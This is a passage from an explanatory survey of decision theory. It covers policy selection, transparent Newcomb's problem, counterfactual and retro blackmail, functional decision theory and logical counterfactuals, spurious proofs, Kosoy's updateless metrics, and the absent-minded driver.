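The derivation fails if an observation depends on what the policy would do at some history, whether or not that history occurs. Changing the policy at g may then change P(g | π), or change what happens in histories outside g. The derivation also fails if one choice takes effect in several places. When an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, changing the agent's policy also changes the copy's move, but the product above treats that move as part of μ. Forgetting can have a similar effect. For example, an absent-minded driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart has to make the same choice at both.

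### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before it chooses. The small box always holds $1,000. The predictor, which makes no mistakes, puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. There are two possible observations and two actions, so there are four deterministic policies:

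| If the large box is full | If it is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | Empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

Both policies that take one box on seeing the large box full are ex ante optimal. They differ only in what they do on seeing it empty, which never happens under either policy.

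Now suppose an agent scores its actions only after seeing the boxes. If the large box is full, taking both scores $1,001,000 and taking only the large one scores $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both scores $1,000 and taking only the large one scores $0. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever it sees, which is the policy in the last row, and leaves with $1,000. No policy in the table earns $1,001,000, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full.

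In the earlier derivation's terms, the score is P(full | π) V(π | full) + P(empty | π) V(π | empty). Switching from one box to both on seeing the large box full raises V(π | full) by $1,000 but lowers P(full | π) from 1 to 0. The history-level calculation includes only the $1,000 gain. Causal and evidential agents make the same history-level calculation, because the agent already knows what is in the box and its choice provides no further evidence about it.

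A small chance of error breaks the tie between the two best policies. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Taking one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty scores $990,010, while always taking one box scores $990,000. Always taking both scores $11,000. Agents that always take both now sometimes find the large box full and leave with $1,001,000, but too rarely to make up for the times it is empty.

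### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to make the same point about threats. A researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial agent from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

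Suppose the virus has been released. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a causal agent pays. An evidential agent also pays, because it already knows the virus is out. But only agents that would pay receive the threat, so a policy of paying loses $100 million and a policy of refusing loses nothing. Policy selection therefore favours refusing, and so does CDT when the choice is what kind of agent to build.

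The advantage of refusing depends on how well the researcher can tell the two kinds of agent apart. Suppose that if an agent would pay, the researcher threatens it with probability q, and if it would refuse, with probability r. If the crash costs exactly $150 million, paying has an expected cost of 100q million dollars and refusing has an expected cost of 150r million. Refusing is better whenever r is less than two-thirds of q. If the researcher threatened everyone, q and r would be equal, and policy selection would favour paying.

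Policy selection here gives up what game theorists call *subgame perfection*, the requirement that a strategy be optimal from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat would hurt her and gain her nothing, so under standard game theory she should let a small theft go. But Bob would not steal from someone who was sure to retaliate. If people rarely steal from those who carry out their threats, it may be worth being such a person, because such a person seldom has to retaliate. Alice's planned response matters even if Bob never steals, because it is what deters him, whereas in an ordinary environment it makes no difference what a policy does at a history it never reaches.

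In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher obtains the agent's original code before the agent can modify itself. In that case, even a causal agent that compares policies will pay.

### Using the policy as evidence

Some theories consider whole policies but still score them after each observation. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways of extending EDT to an agent that acts repeatedly. An *action-evidential* agent predicts its next observation from its history and the action it is about to take. A *policy-evidential* agent also treats what it would do at every later step as evidence. Their probabilities for the next observation are

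- action-evidential: μ(eₜ | history, aₜ)
- policy-evidential: μ(eₜ | history, aₜ, πₜ₊₁:ₘ)

where πₜ₊₁:ₘ is the agent's policy from the next step to the end of its life. The two theories coincide when the agent has only one decision left.

In one of their examples where the two agents disagree, a parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and also attracts people to cats. Before possibly meeting a kitten, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent knows it would not pet the kitten, treats this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent would draw that conclusion only after meeting a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Planning not to pet a kitten does not remove a parasite, so taking more of the policy into account makes the evidential agent's choice worse here.

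Everitt and colleagues require the policy to be optimal at every history. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent might also seem able to make rain less likely by planning to do something very out of character whenever it rains. The requirement rules this out because, once it had rained, the agent would usually have no reason to carry out such a plan.

This requirement distinguishes policy-level evaluation from policy-evidential theory, in which the agent treats its whole future policy as evidence but takes past observations as given and scores the policy again after each one. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Either kind of evidential agent would take both boxes after looking, so it avoids looking. The best policies for the transparent boxes take only one box even when the agent can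 see that box is full, so they don't require the agent to avoid information.

Everitt and colleagues found only one natural extension of CDT. A causal agent could imagine intervening on just its next action, or on all its later actions too. They prove that both give the same probabilities for the next observation, since intervening on a later action provides no evidence about anything earlier.

A causal agent therefore needs some other way to influence a prediction. In one example, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the predictor has not yet made its prediction, the causal agent signs. The fine is larger than the $1,000 it would gain from taking both, so it takes one box and leaves with $700,000 instead of $1,000. The evidential agents don't sign, because they would take one box anyway.

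### A policy node in a causal graph

Barnett proposes a causal theory in which the agent can influence the prediction without a contract. In *policy-based causal decision theory*, the causal graph contains a node for the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the act and another runs from the policy to the prediction, which determines what is in the box. An agent using ordinary CDT sets the act by hand, so the prediction stays fixed. Barnett's agent uses the same graph but sets the policy by hand, so the act and the prediction both change. The score of act a is

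EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(POLICY = πₐ)) U(o)

where πₐ means being the kind of agent that does a in this problem, and "do" marks a value set by hand. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing scores $1,000. In the smoking lesion case, no arrow runs from the policy to the lesion, so the agent smokes. Barnett rejects an evidential version of the theory because it would recommend not smoking.

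A critic could object that the agent chooses an act and has no control over its policy. Barnett replies that a policy is a collection of choices, one for each decision problem, so an agent free to choose in this problem is also free to choose that part of its policy. He goes further and says that choosing to take one box means choosing to have been a one-boxer all along. A causal theorist could accept the graph and still deny this, because the policy had already affected the prediction before the agent began to deliberate. Barnett acknowledges that a defender of CDT may regard the effects of changing the policy as irrelevant to the decision.

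He also discusses a case in which following the best overall plan seems clearly wrong. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The agent remembers only that it preregistered with probability p. Signing up has an expected value of 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so the agent should sign up only if p is at least one half. But the best overall plan was to preregister and then sign up, so an agent that carried out its part of this plan would sign up however small p was.

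Barnett avoids this result by treating two policies as different only if they disagree about the present choice. The probability of having preregistered is then p under both policies, so the agent gets the same answer as under CDT. Barnett considers the objection that this restriction is ad hoc, since more detailed policies could also specify whether the agent preregistered. He replies that an agent unsure about its past act already treats that act as independent of the policy it now controls. This gives a sensible answer in the gym case, but someone has to decide which past acts belong to the policy before the theory can score any policy.

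Adding a policy node isn't enough when the boxes are transparent. If the agent conditions on seeing a full box, it again treats as fixed the contents that its policy was supposed to influence. Barnett accepts that the agent must sometimes avoid conditioning on its observations. He considers this essential for dealing with predictors and simulations, and an advantage when the agent needs to give assurances that others can rely on.

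### Knowingly taking a loss

The main objection to policy selection is that the agent sometimes accepts a loss it knows it could avoid. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz maintains that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000, but he doesn't think this makes one-boxing rational. The loss is larger in the blackmail case if the researcher can make mistakes. An agent committed to refusing may then receive the threat anyway and lose $150 million when it could have lost $100 million.

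Defenders reply that the objection compares actions in a situation that depends on the agent's policy. An agent willing to take the extra $1,000 would probably not have found the large box full, and an agent willing to pay would have attracted more threats. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent should act as if it can't tell whether the virus is really out or exists only in the researcher's prediction. The researcher will predict whatever the agent decides, and will use that prediction to decide whether to release the virus.

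This explains why the policy scores well, but a causal theorist can accept that and still deny that each act under the policy is rational, just as they can for acts that come from a useful disposition. Policy selection still has a practical advantage for agent designers, because the agent doesn't need to buy contracts or rewrite itself before each such problem.

A commenter on *SUDT* raised another form of the objection. An agent might care only about what happens in the world it knows it is in. It would then give no weight to outcomes in worlds that its observations have ruled out, and would choose as if it had updated. The author replied that preferences are part of the decision problem, so an agent with such preferences should choose differently. But the author did not claim to have them, and would still care somewhat about the real world even as an unconscious computation that could influence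 it. The author also saw a problem with using such preferences to explain updating. If a choice affects whether the agent exists, its decision would depend on how much utility it assigned to outcomes in which it doesn't exist, and ordinary updating doesn't require that number.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* defends these choices differently, as something like cooperation with one's past self rather than as a matter of decision theory. On this view, leaving the $1,000 behind resembles keeping a promise after receiving what was offered in exchange for it.

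Barnett discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a burglar threatens to kill a homeowner's children unless he gets the gold in the safe. The burglar may also kill the whole family if he thinks they will report his car's number. The homeowner can take a drug that causes temporary madness, which would make threats useless and make it less likely that anyone will record the number. Barnett thinks that an agent following the best policy would not record the number even if the burglar had already left and the drug had proved unnecessary. The homeowner should still take the drug, because the burglar cannot predict the homeowner's policy or learn it in any other way.

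## Changing the output of the decision procedure everywhere it runs

Scoring whole policies specifies when the agent compares its options, but not what else changes with each option. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that ranks policies but holds its copy's move fixed still defects. The same problem can arise in the blackmail case, which policy selection seemed to solve.

### Retro blackmail

In that case, a researcher releases a virus only if sure that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it, and the crash would cost the agent $150 million. A causal agent that ranks policies in advance refuses to pay, because its policy helps to cause the researcher's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein change one detail, which is that the researcher now works from the code the agent started out with:

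1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows this, has a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent, after any rewriting, would pay.
4. If the answer is yes, the researcher releases the virus.
5. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

Suppose that at step 2 the agent compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. Let p be the probability that the researcher expects payment. Nothing the agent does now can change the original code or what the researcher concludes from it, so the causal calculation uses the same p for both policies. The expected cost is 100p million dollars for paying and 150p million for refusing. Paying is cheaper for any p above zero, so the agent keeps its policy of paying. The researcher can work this out from the original code, and so releases the virus.

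If the agent were certain of receiving the threat, it would even spend $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse. It would also reject the modification if someone offered it before the theft, because a later blackmailer could still find the original program and ask what a fresh instance of it would do, and a causal agent treats that instance's decision as independent of its own. The programmers could have written the original code to refuse, but the agent will never make that change itself.

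The result changes if the researcher's instance changes along with the agent. Both start from the same program and face the same choice. If that program ends up refusing, the researcher foresees this and the agent loses nothing, whereas the agent loses $100 million if it ends up paying. The agent therefore refuses, even though it scores the same two policies at the same moment as before.

### One node for every instance

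FDT turns this reasoning into a general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the graphs of CDT and the operation of setting a node by hand, but the node they set is the output of the decision procedure and not the physical act. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

where V is the utility of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities, G is its graph and x is what it has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable for whatever the procedure returns when given those inputs. The agent's model thus includes a variable for the agent's own output, which is harmless because the agent can set the variable without knowing its value.

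In a causal graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's move has a node with an arrow to the agent's payoff. Setting one move leaves the other unchanged. The FDT graph adds a node for the output of the program both players run, with an arrow to each move. Setting this node changes both moves together, so the agent cooperates.

The graph for Newcomb's problem also has the decision procedure at the top, with arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. A separate node, for whether the predictor gets this case right, also points to the prediction. The prediction determines the opaque box's contents, which together with the act determine the payoff. Setting the top node changes both the act and the prediction, so, with a reliable predictor, taking one box scores higher, as it does under EDT.

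Barnett's graph looks similar, with the agent's policy at the top, but a policy in Barnett's sense is a fact about one agent and affects the rest of the graph through ordinary causes. The top node in FDT stands for what a certain function returns for a certain input. This is a mathematical fact, so the node can have arrows to a copy that shares no history with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and one by aliens, which must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both work. They call the relation *subjunctive dependence* and count causal dependence as a special case.

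An FDT agent uses an observation to select which node it sets, whereas a causal agent updates its probabilities on the observation. With transparent boxes, one node is the procedure's output on seeing a full box and another is its output on seeing an empty one. An agent that sees a full box sets the first node. If it sets that node to "both boxes", the prediction changes, the box is probably empty, and the other node probably controls what the agent does. The resulting scores are the same as under policy selection. This version chooses an output for one observation at a time, as UDT1 does, so it can have the same problem with labelled copies. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses whole policies.

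An FDT agent sticks with one box even when it could seemingly gain another $1,000 by taking both. It is almost certain that it will take one box, so it is confident that the box is full. But it evaluates taking both boxes by considering what would be in the box if its procedure returned "both boxes", rather than what it believes is there now. By its graph, the box would then probably be empty.

In the evidential blackmail case, an FDT agent refuses to pay because no arrow runs from its decision to the scandal. A causal agent also refuses, but they disagree about what would have happened had they paid. The causal agent would say that the letter would have arrived anyway, which means that a perfect predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent would say that, given the scandal, no letter would have arrived.

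Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can do worse by relying on hypotheticals in which perfect predictors fail. In Death in Damascus, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, based on a perfect prediction of where the agent will be. The agent can stay or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and it values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent that expects to stay would rather flee, but once it expects to flee, it would rather stay. James Joyce's version of causal decision theory (CDT) lets the agent settle at a 50.05% probability of staying, where each option scores $499,500.

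Suppose someone offers the agent, for $1, a coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give the agent a real 50% chance of survival. The causal calculation values the coin at $499,500 before the price, the same value it already assigns to staying or fleeing, so the agent turns the offer down and dies. An FDT agent would buy the coin. Without the coin, it would stay in Damascus and save the $1,000. *On Functional Decision Theory* replies that most causal decision theorists don't agree that CDT goes wrong in cases of this kind.

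### Looking for proofs instead of arrows

FDT requires the agent to consider what would happen if its program returned something it does not return. For a deterministic program, this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, much like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Such suppositions are called *logical counterfactuals*. Statisticians have methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a comparable method for graphs of logical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

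Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that doesn't need a graph. They treat the environment as a program E() that contains the agent's program A() and computes an outcome. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and policy π, it looks for a proof of the sentence "if A() = π, then E() = o" from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. It returns the first policy for which there is such a proof.

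In retro blackmail, the possible outcomes are losses of 0, 100 and 150 million dollars. The procedure first looks for an action that provably leads to a loss of 0. It finds no such proof for paying, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. If the agent refuses, the researcher's instance of the program also refuses, so the researcher never makes the threat. The procedure can prove this, so it returns "refuse". It doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because the proof already accounts for the copy's output.

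This defines the best policy but is not a practical algorithm, since no computer can determine in general whether a proof exists. It also gives no guidance when outcomes depend on chance, because a policy may then not guarantee any particular outcome.

The word "if" creates a further difficulty. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so anything follows from an action the agent will not take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take either $5 or $10, receives the amount it takes, and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

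The agent seems certain to take the $10, since no honest account of the problem has the $5 paying more. But consider the sentence S: "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0." Given enough time to search, the agent can prove S:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because taking $5 pays $5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
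3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this too.
4. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, whenever the axioms prove that a sentence is true if provable, they prove the sentence itself. They therefore prove S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thought would not help the agent, because the statement about the $10 is true under the standard logical reading, and it is true because the agent believed it and acted on it.

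Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates its own program. The argument, which they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is that if there were a proof that the procedure would not choose some policy, it would follow that the policy led to the best outcome, and the procedure would choose it. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. Logicians have studied a restatement of this search under the name *modal UDT*.

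The protection does not extend to other programs. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure evaluates a program that always outputs Low. The procedure can easily prove that this program never outputs Med, and therefore that if it outputs Med the payoff is 3. If the procedure tries Med first, it will report Med as the best policy. It isn't clear what the right answer would mean here. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent that could have chosen High.

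Using probabilities would allow for chance, but an agent that is certain of its own action cannot condition on taking a different one. Making it slightly uncertain may not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If the agent nearly always takes the $1, then whenever it takes the $100, a ray has probably hit it, and it loses $900 overall. Conditioning on its action therefore favours the $1, and taking the $1 keeps its belief about what happens when it takes the $100 accurate. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent never tries the better option in circumstances that would correct its mistake.

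### What counts as the same computation

In the examples so far, someone had already decided which parts of the world depend on the agent's procedure. This is easiest for exact copies, but even they may be hard to recognise. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an agent could identify its own program if someone had written it in another programming language or disguised it.

There may not always be a fact about whether two machines compute the same function. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two compute the same function if the foreign sign has the opposite meaning to ours and different functions if it has the same meaning, but nothing inside the machine settles which meaning it has.

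A defender of FDT can reply that the label doesn't matter, as long as the agent can work out one program's output from the other's. An agent that can prove how to translate between two programming languages can show that its twin will cooperate if the agent does. I think this answer works well for copies whose code looks different. It works less well for predictors that use a simplified model of the agent, because there may be no proof that connects the model's output to the agent's.

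Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a second node pointing to the opponent's move, to represent the random element. This opponent's program refers directly to the agent's program, but another agent might act on a rough idea of how the first agent thinks, and its program would not mention the first agent. That leaves open whether the rough idea would have been different if the first agent's program had returned something else.

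Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors in a model of an agent weaken the dependence of its output on the agent's decision procedure but don't remove it. They distinguish this dependence from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. In the smoking case, choosing not to smoke would likewise not change whether the agent has the lesion, so an FDT agent smokes.

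The distinction is hard to state in a way that an agent could apply. Suppose a predictor checks only for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. An agent that learned that its procedure returns "one box" would become more confident that it lacked the gene and that the box was full. If FDT counted this as a reason to take one box, it would be a form of EDT. FDT's supporters want it to recommend taking both boxes, because the procedure's output has no influence on the gene.

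A defender of FDT might say that the agent should vary only other computations, and a gene is not a computation. But the predictor could use a computer to read the gene and decide whether to fill the box. The box would then depend on a computation whose output is correlated with the agent's, even though the agent has no influence over it. So FDT needs a relation between computations that is narrower than correlation and broader than being identical, and nobody has defined one.

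Defenders point out that causal theorists have a similar problem, because it is hard to define an intervention without already using the idea of a cause. That is a fair point about definitions. In practice, though, researchers can often learn what causes what by intervening and observing the results, whereas nobody can run an experiment in which a function returns a different value for the same input.

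In Neal's majority predictor case, FDT's recommendation can depend on the missing definition. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most participants take one box. If more than half of them run the agent's decision procedure, its output determines what is in the box, and FDT recommends taking one. If only a few do, the output can't change the majority, and FDT recommends taking both. Real participants who have had similar educations and read some of the same arguments are somewhere between these two cases, and FDT provides no way to determine where.

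### Schwarz's objections

One objection in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is that there is no good model of what it means to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians usually suppose one to derive a contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. If FDT worked that way, then supposing, falsely, that it recommended both boxes would imply that the opaque box was empty and also that it contained $1 million and a round square.

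Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent under the supposition, because the agent would presumably still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something that follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's mathematical foundation for expected utility carries over to FDT, but that foundation requires coherent probabilities. Another worry is that if FDT had given a different answer to one problem, it might also have given different answers to others. An agent might then choose an act because of its advantages in some other problem.

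Yudkowsky and Soares described the gap as technical because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. But nobody knows whether that conjecture is true, whereas an agent that has worked out what its own program returns has to suppose something it knows to be false. Their better point is that the agent needs only a theory of how particular predictors would respond to a different output, not a theory of all such suppositions.

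Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be mathematical. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility. This would handle retro blackmail, provided that being that kind of agent includes having had different original code. It might not cover a twin on another planet who arrived at the same procedure independently, since the twin could stay the same when the agent is supposed to be different. The change would therefore lose some cases, though perhaps only ones that few people care about.

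In Schwarz's *Procreation* case, an agent is deciding whether to have children, which would make its life miserable. It has reason to think that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the agent might never have existed, and it would rather exist miserably than not at all. If a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 6 and never existing 0, and a policy of not having children gives the agent a one-half chance of never having existed, then having children scores 6 and not having them scores 5. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable. An agent that follows causal decision theory doesn't have children, because it treats its own existence as settled.

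Several commenters replied that the case is impossible. The father's existence did not depend on his own choice in the way the child's does, so he would have had the same reason only if his own father had it too, and so on back through the generations. Some ancestor must have lacked it. Schwarz answered that the agent needs only some reason to believe that its father faced the same choice, and that belief may be false. I think this answer successfully defends his claim about what FDT recommends. It is less clear that the case shows causal agents doing better, because the two kinds of agent do not face the same payoffs, as another commenter objected.

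Schwarz finds it absurd to refuse a blackmailer who demands $1 once and could otherwise ruin the agent. A commenter pointed out that FDT does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer mistakenly threatens enough agents who would refuse. With a $1 demand and a $100,000 loss, the agent would refuse only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatened fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz replied that one can still imagine a blackmailer that reliable, which is true, although such blackmailers would be very rare.

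Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of cooperation by changing what the agent cares about. Suppose two clones each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 10. An agent that cares about its clone's sentence as much as its own adds the two together. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if the agent also stays silent and 10 if it confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so even a causal agent has reason to stay silent. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise. A commenter objected that this proposal blurs the difference between an agent's goals and its strategy.

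The comments on *On Functional Decision Theory* describe a more practical case. Three identical autopilots control an aircraft by majority vote, so that a fault in one cannot crash the aircraft. Normally the other two work and agree, so a single autopilot's output makes no difference. An autopilot using causal decision theory would then have no reason to prefer good steering commands to bad ones.

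Schwarz reworked this as a vote by three human pilots who have the same information and must either go on or divert. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and their disagreement would suggest that something has gone wrong and that diverting is safer. So pilots who follow CDT would seemingly all vote to divert, even when everything is probably fine and they should go on. Schwarz called this perplexing, and thought it might be a Newcomb-like problem that is relatively easy to set up. A pilot who follows FDT would treat all three votes as varying together. The commenter doubted that FDT would do better with the autopilots, because supposing a different output on every similar past occasion would conflict with the instrument readings. Schwarz, however, did not see why the aircraft would crash.

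### Scoring a program without being told where it runs

An agent in a physical world isn't given a list of its copies. It sees particles or pixels and has to work out from them where its program is running. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has tried to build this step into the definition of a program's score.

Her updateless intelligence metric, from 2014, starts from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They had scored an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, but in their measure the agent stands outside the environment and nothing in the environment can copy it or interfere with it. Kosoy's score for a program q uses two universes:

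I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L( U(Y_D) | Q(X_T) = q ) ] | N ]

X is an ideal universe in which the agent's computer always works properly, and N is a description of that computer. Q gives the program the computer contains. Y is the physical universe, where the computer may break or have copies, and U is the utility of what happens there. T and D are random programs that generate X and Y, with shorter programs more likely. The innermost expectation, E_L, is over logical uncertainty and estimates the utility of the physical universe if the ideal computer contains q.

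The formula doesn't specify where q runs in the physical universe. If Y contains two machines whose programs come from the same process that loads the ideal computer, then supposing that this process produces q affects both machines. If they played a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, both moves would change together. In effect, the score measures how good a decision it would be for whatever process builds the agent to give it program q.

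Kosoy estimates the utility using random proofs. The estimate for each binary digit is the probability that a random string encodes a proof that the digit is 1 if the program is q, given that the string encodes either a proof that the digit is 1 or a proof that it is 0 under the same supposition. False suppositions are still a problem, because if it is provable that the ideal computer contains a program other than q, both answers have proofs, and the estimate depends on which proofs are shorter.

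The metric also needs the description of the ideal computer, a way to read its program, and a utility function that applies to every possible universe. The last requirement is demanding. Kosoy considers an agent that cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. To extend its preferences to other universes, she interprets each as a grid, applies the original utility to the cells that obey the rules, and adds a separate value for the cells that don't.

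*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later paper by Kosoy and Appel, addresses more directly which computations the world runs. Its agent considers hypotheses that cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and works out, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes. The agent can then look for its own program among them.

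Intuitively, the world runs a program if the physical facts depend on the program's result. This makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the result, since the physical facts can't depend on a sum the agent already knows, like 2 + 2. The theory represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions because ordinary probabilities don't express the right kind of uncertainty. With them, nearly every program counts as running all the time.

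Kosoy and Appel allow the description of physical states to differ from one hypothesis to another, so the agent's preferences have to refer to computations instead of a fixed list of physical objects. The agent still has to start with its own source code and with hypotheses that connect computations to physics. The theory also restricts the agent's preferences so that running an additional computation can never make a world worse. Kosoy regards the apparent conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory. Most people would think a world worse if it ran an additional computation that amounted to someone's suffering.

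## Treating copies as one player who does not know which copy it is

Given a list of every point at which the agent's program will have to choose, game theorists can handle copies by treating all of those choices as moves by a single player with a poor memory. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart, so it must follow the same rule, possibly a random one, at every point in the group. A player has *imperfect recall* if it reaches an information set without knowing something it knew earlier. It is also *absentminded* if it can pass through the same information set twice, since on the second visit it won't know it has been there before.

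The player can be an organisation or a set of copies, as well as a forgetful person. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention an older reading by J. R. Isbell, in which the player is an organisation whose members have the same interests and follow the same instructions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, add the case of one AI agent running in several places, where one copy doesn't know what another has just learned. Two copies that see different labels, as in Dai's example, become one player with two information sets. If they see the same thing, they share one information set, and any change in the rule affects both.

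### The absent-minded driver

In the standard example, from Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver in a bar plans his trip home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

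If he can't randomise, he can plan either to exit, which pays 0, or to continue, which pays 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting would pay 2 on average. He now wants to exit, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit.

Suppose instead that he can randomise, and that he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his score in the bar is

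V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit scores 1.25, while the best policy, p = 2/3, scores 4/3. Randomising helps because it lets one instruction produce different actions at the two exits. Isbell had proved that a player who is not absentminded can always do at least as well without randomising.

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are correlated only because of his imperfect memory. No predictor is involved, but the driver, like an agent with a copy, must ask how much else changes when he changes his decision.

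### Reconsidering at an exit

Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and reaches an exit. Let α be his probability that it is the first one. Piccione and Rubinstein first let him choose a new p for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff is then

α[4p(1 − p) + p²] + (1 − α)[4(1 − p) + p]

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), provided α is at least 3/7. This equals 2/3 only if α = 1, so he keeps to his plan only if he is certain that he is at the first exit. But someone who follows the plan over many trips reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so α should be 0.6. The best p is then 1/3, half of what he planned.

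Changing p also changes how often he reaches the second exit, and so changes α. The only policy he would keep after reconsidering in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Evaluated from the bar, that policy scores about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the original plan.

This calculation lets the driver change his behaviour at a later exit but not at an earlier one. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency between planning and acting. On their view, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now:

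| | If this is the first exit (60%) | If it is the second (40%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Turn off | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The two actions tie, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. This is CDT applied to a single visit, and it avoids the conflict by assuming that one decision doesn't determine a later one.

In a second paper, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply by asking why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances later. They also criticise Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to replace the driver with two independent agents, either of whom may be the first to choose. In Gilboa's game, one agent could always turn off while the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. A single driver could not do this, because he has to use the same rule at both exits.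 They conclude that the usual model does not specify what a decision controls, and that there are several reasonable ways to specify it.

### Generalised thirding

The driver's 60% figure is an example of a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several decision points one is at. The rule that produces it is *generalised thirding*, which Piccione and Rubinstein had called consistency. If #(s) is the number of times decision point s occurs, the agent's probability of being at s under policy π is

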